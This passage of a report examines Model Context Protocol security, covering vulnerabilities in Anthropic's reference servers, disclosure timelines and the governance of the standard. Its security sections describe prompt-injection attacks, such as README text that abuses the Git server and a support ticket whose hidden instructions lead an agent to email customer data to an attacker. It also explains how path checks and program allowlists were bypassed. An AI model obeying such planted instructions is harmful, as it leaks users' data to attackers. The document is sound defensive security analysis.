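The researchers wanted the SDKs to block high-risk programs such as command shells by default, but their own results are evidence against this approach. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a short list of programs, and the researchers bypassed both lists by passing a command through the arguments of an allowed program. An SDK filter would be open to the same bypass if it allowed npx, but blocking npx would stop many legitimate servers. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* adds that an attacker who controls both the command and the server can move the malicious code into the server.

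Stricter filters can work inside a single product. According to Penligent, LiteLLM's fix uses a list of allowed programs, tightens the rules on who may test a new server, and rechecks old entries when they run. LiteLLM's developers can decide which programs their product needs to start, but the SDK's maintainers would have to decide that for everyone who uses the SDK.

With **manifest-only execution**, the developer lists the permitted launch commands in a fixed file, and users pick a server by name. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow and Letta AI, because outsiders could not have supplied their own commands. The approach works well for hosted platforms but less well for desktop editors, where users expect to add their own servers and an agent that can edit the manifest can still add a malicious entry.

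A **"dangerous mode" flag** would make the SDK refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option acknowledging the risk. But the SDK receives only text and can't determine whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. If every stdio launch needed the flag, developers would copy it from the example code without thinking. The flag would still show developers a warning, and security teams could search their code for the flag.

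Marketplaces would require a signed security manifest from an identified developer. This addresses the nine marketplaces that published the test server, but the marketplaces would have to implement it themselves, since changing the SDK would not accomplish it.

So no single change would have protected everyone, and Anthropic had good reason to refuse a filter, but its case for refusing the flag is much weaker. A developer who sets the flag can still run any command, which answers the usual defence, reported by bdtechtalks, that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, made essentially this point to the same publication. The flag would have broken existing code until developers updated it, which is a real drawback at MCP's scale, but the maintainers accepted that kind of disruption when they rewrote the authorization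 rules. A manifest mode offered alongside the present one would have left existing code working.

The NSA took a similar middle position in its May 2026 guidance. It attributes the danger of arbitrary code execution to "some MCP implementations" and tells organisations to sandbox their tools and check every input. But it describes the protocol as underspecified and concludes that secure defaults must come from "implementation rigor, proper coding practices, clearer protocol specifications, and robust validation tools". Product developers can supply three of these themselves, but clearer specifications have to come from the maintainers.

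## Stewardship: who answers for flaws

Stewardship of an open standard means keeping it usable and safe for the people who build on it. For MCP, this work consists of writing the specification, maintaining the official code, receiving vulnerability reports, and warning users. A company usually does all of this for its own product, but with an open standard, different people may do each part. A researcher who finds a flaw may therefore not know who should fix it.

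Anthropic led all four during MCP's first year. Its record is easiest to check for the programs it published itself, because the researchers who found flaws in them also published the dates.

### Flaws in four of Anthropic's own programs

The MCP Inspector, an official tool for testing servers, consists of a web page and a proxy that runs on the developer's machine and starts the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy ran launch commands from anyone who could reach it, without requiring a login. A malicious website could send it a command through the developer's browser. *CVE-2025-49596*, an entry on the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

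The security company Tenable had trouble reporting the flaw. According to its *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact on 6 March 2025 because its own disclosure policy conflicted with that of HackerOne, the platform Anthropic used to take reports. Anthropic twice asked Tenable to use HackerOne anyway before confirming a contact on 25 March. Tenable sent the details the next day and asked for updates four times before Anthropic confirmed a fix on 13 June.

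The fix required the web page to present a session token to the proxy and added a check on which website a request comes from. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, thanked Anthropic for acting promptly. Lumelsky's company, Oligo, had separately reported the browser attack on 18 April and waited eight weeks for the fix, while Tenable waited eleven.

The following year, OX Security found much the same fault in LangFlow, where a stranger could choose the launch command. Anthropic treated the fault in the Inspector as a critical vulnerability and restricted who could send commands, without restricting the commands themselves. That fits its later position that the stdio design is sound. But Anthropic's own developers had made the mistake the company now relies on other developers to avoid.

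The Filesystem reference server lets a model read and write files, but only in folders the user has allowed. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to bypass this restriction, which the security company Cymulate reported to Anthropic. The server checked only whether a path began with the name of an allowed folder, so permission for `allow_dir` also covered a neighbouring folder called `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. It also mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The code detected that a link led outside the allowed folder, but faulty error handling then made it check the folder containing the link, which passed. During testing, Claude commented that it had reached a folder missing from its list and that this might be a security vulnerability. GitLab's advisories, *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), appeared on the day of the patch.

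Anthropic was slower to accept the flaws in its Git server, which lets a model work with code repositories. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three:

- Users could restrict the server to one repository, but the code never compared that setting with the path in a request.
- A tool for creating repositories worked in any folder.
- Another tool passed its input straight to Git, so an attacker could add an option that overwrote a file.

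An attacker could exploit all three flaws through prompt injection, such as text planted in a project's README file. Cyata reported the first two on 24 June 2025, and the next day the reviewers marked the report "informative", a HackerOne label for reports that call for no immediate action. Cyata then found the third flaw, worked out how to run code by combining the Git server with a tool that can write files, and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

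The three CVEs came out on 17 December, but one of the flaws had been fixed earlier. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143*, an outside contributor's change had removed the repository-creating tool by version 2025.9.25. These version numbers appear to be dates (the Filesystem patch of 1 July is 2025.7.1), so the fix was probably available for almost twelve weeks before users had a public reason to install it. The warning about the overwriting flaw came slightly before the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) advises users to update to version 2025.12.17 "when it is released", and Cyata recommends the next day's version. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) rates the missing path check at 6.4 out of 10, well below the Inspector flaw.

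Anthropic never fixed an SQL injection flaw in the SQLite reference server, which connects a model to a database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* explains that the server pasted a user's text into a database command, so the text could contain additional commands. In Trend Micro's example, an attacker submits a support ticket that creates a second ticket with hidden instructions. An AI agent later reads the second ticket as a normal request and emails customer data to the attacker. Anthropic had already archived the server, making its code read-only, and replied that the flaw was "out of scope".

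| Program | Details sent in 2025 | First reply | Fix | Days to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector | 26 March | 26 March | 13 June | 79 |
| Filesystem server | 30 March | 1 May | 1 July | 93 |
| SQLite server | 11 June | "out of scope" (no date given) | none | none |
| Git server: repository-creating tool | 24 June | 25 June, "informative" | probably 25 September | 93 |
| Git server: missing path check | 24 June | 25 June, "informative" | mid-December | about 176 |
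| Git server: overwriting flaw | 6 July | 24 July, case reopened | mid-December | about 164 |

### Examples that people install

Anthropic's defence in the SQLite case was that the server was only a demonstration. By February 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers were calling the reference servers "educational examples" in their security policy and limiting bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) to the SDKs that Anthropic maintains. A copy of the policy from November 2025 has no such notice. In another version, in use by the end of February and apparently the later of the two February versions, the maintainers declare the repository not eligible for vulnerability reporting at all.

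Refusing to pay for reports gives researchers less reason to look for flaws, but Anthropic could still fix whatever they found. Refusing the reports themselves is harder to defend, because a researcher who found another flaw in the Git server would have no obvious private way to report it.

Critics object that people install these servers even if Anthropic calls them examples. Anthropic's launch announcement offered several of them as ready-made connections to popular services. Trend Micro accepts that the SQLite code was clearly labelled as a reference implementation, but notes that users had forked (copied) it more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. That figure probably overstates the exposure, because GitHub counts forks for a whole repository and the SQLite server shared one with many other servers.

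The Postgres reference server is better evidence. Datadog Security Labs found that the supposedly read-only server would execute arbitrary database commands. Anthropic had archived it in May 2025 too, yet FAUN.dev's *MCP vulnerability case study* reports about 21,000 installations a week from npm and 1,000 downloads from Docker. Some of these are automated, but people set up the automation. Zed Industries, one of MCP's launch partners, published a fixed copy.

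Anthropic sometimes responded to a report by archiving the affected server. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how a model using the Slack server could leak data through link previews. The author reported this on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. Archiving stops development but doesn't remove the program from anyone's machine. Anthropic could reasonably decline to maintain demonstrations indefinitely, but warning users takes much less work, and an advisory can reach people through automated security scanners long after development has ended.

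The difference between coding errors and design flaws only partly explains what Anthropic fixes. It fixed the flaws in Inspector, Filesystem and Git, where the code failed to enforce a limit it should have enforced. But it declined to fix the SQL injection flaw in SQLite, which is also a coding error, saying it had retired the program. Its response to design criticism has varied too. The maintainers redesigned authorization within three months of the first complaints, but they declined to change how local servers start over stdio, where the code works as intended, or to require hosts to ask for approval.

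### The handover of 9 December 2025

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with Block and OpenAI. The foundation is a directed fund, meaning that companies pay for a particular purpose and a governing board decides how to spend the money. Block contributed goose, a framework for AI agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents guidance about a project.

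The three founders are also Platinum members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 18 Gold and 23 Silver members on the same day.

The board controls the budget, strategic investments, member recruitment and approval of new projects. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) post on the handover, each project keeps "full autonomy over their technical direction", and "for MCP little changes". Anthropic also said the governance model would "remain unchanged". The donation changed MCP's legal home and funding but left technical decisions with the people already making them.

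The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work under rules they introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers look after individual SDKs and other components, core maintainers steer the specification, and lead maintainers have the final say. According to the MCP governance page, a lead maintainer can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. The changes then need approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, and from two-thirds of the core maintainers.

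Both of MCP's lead maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra has held the role from the start, at first with his MCP co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, according to the Model Context Protocol governance proposal. Den Delimarsky, who had joined Anthropic from Microsoft, became a lead maintainer in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

The eight-member core group includes the lead maintainers. At least one more member, Paul Carleton, works for Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies three members from other companies: Clare Liguori of AWS, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Together, those three could block a change to the governance rules but not propose one.

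Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. This stops a sponsor from buying a vote, but one company could still employ everyone who holds a veto.

### Who could have changed the SDKs in January 2026

OX reported the stdio issue four weeks after the handover. The Linux Foundation had promised not to dictate MCP's technical direction, and the fund's board had no authority over the code. That authority belonged to each SDK's maintainers, who can change their own repository without asking anyone. But flyingpenguin lists ten official SDKs, so protecting every developer would have required making the same change in each one.

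Changing the specification would have required a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which a maintainer sponsors and the core maintainers vote on. Soria Parra, apparently the only lead maintainer at the time, could have vetoed either kind of change. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) announced on 23 January that Inna Harper and Basil Hosmer were leaving the core group.

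So Anthropic, as a company, no longer had formal authority over the SDKs. OX Security nevertheless described MCP in April as "created and maintained by Anthropic" and asked Anthropic for the fix. It also noted that Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model for securing other people's software, and called for the same commitment "closer to home". OX said Anthropic did not object to the publication.

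The critics had good practical reasons to go to Anthropic. The person with the veto was on its staff, the reference servers' security policy directed researchers to its HackerOne page as late as November 2025, and it was still offering bounties for flaws in the SDKs it maintained. Anthropic also defended the design as its own. In the reply that flyingpenguin prints, it begins its defence with "we believe", and none of the published accounts mentions a referral to the maintainers or the Linux Foundation.

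Other companies also deserve some of the blame, however. Engineers from Microsoft and OpenAI could have backed a proposal, though it's far from certain that one would have passed. Amazon and Google are both Platinum members of the fund. Amazon declined to treat the behaviour in its own MCP code as a flaw, and flyingpenguin reports that Google called the problem in its Gemini CLI a known issue with no fix planned soon.

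### What shared governance has added

The procedure for reporting flaws has changed the most. Under the current Model Context Protocol security policy, researchers report flaws privately through GitHub to the maintainers of the affected SDK or of the specification, and no longer have to go through Anthropic's HackerOne page. The maintainers who receive a report check whether other SDKs have the same flaw, then coordinate to release the fixes and advisories together. Otherwise an attacker could read the fix for the Python SDK and use the same flaw against programs built on the TypeScript SDK. If the specification caused the flaw, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. The policy covers the specification and the SDKs, so it does little for users of the reference servers.

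The maintainers also set up a Security Interest Group, open to anyone, to review threats and direct reports to the right people. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, names two facilitators, Delimarsky and Carleton, both of Anthropic. The listed participants come from GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom. The group's scope includes isolating local servers from the rest of the machine and verifying the programs that clients start, both of which are close to OX's concerns.

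An interest group can only identify problems, and a separate working group has to develop the solution. Nobody was assigned to four of the six items on the June agenda. One of those four was how to treat a tool that changes after the user has approved it, the weakness behind the WhatsApp attack of spring 2025. In June the group planned to meet every two weeks, but by November the Model Context Protocol page about the group described monthly calls.

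Outside experts contribute through the same group. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a paper that separates familiar security threats made worse by AI from new ones and proposes defences for each. It also covers how companies should manage agents' identities and vet the servers they install. The interest group's charter includes working with the coalition on the project's best-practices guide, so the coalition's advice can reach the official documentation, although most of the guide is not binding.

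In 2026 the maintainers adopted a formal deprecation policy, under which they announce that a feature will be removed before they remove it. Soria Parra and Delimarsky presented it in May as a way to let the protocol evolve "without breaking what you’ve built", and the July revision was the first to follow it. Advance notice helps developers who struggled to keep up with the early authorization changes, but an unsafe feature can remain in the specification during the notice period, which is at least a year for dynamic client registration.

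The maintainers plan to publish a revision of the protocol every six months and to start planning each one eight months ahead, according to a Model Context Protocol post from November 2026. A security proposal that misses one release would normally wait another six months, though the SDK maintainers can patch their own code at any time.

The August roadmap by Soria Parra and Delimarsky includes a plan for local servers to use the newer HTTP transport's messages over stdio, so that developers have only one transport to support. The client would still start the server with a command.
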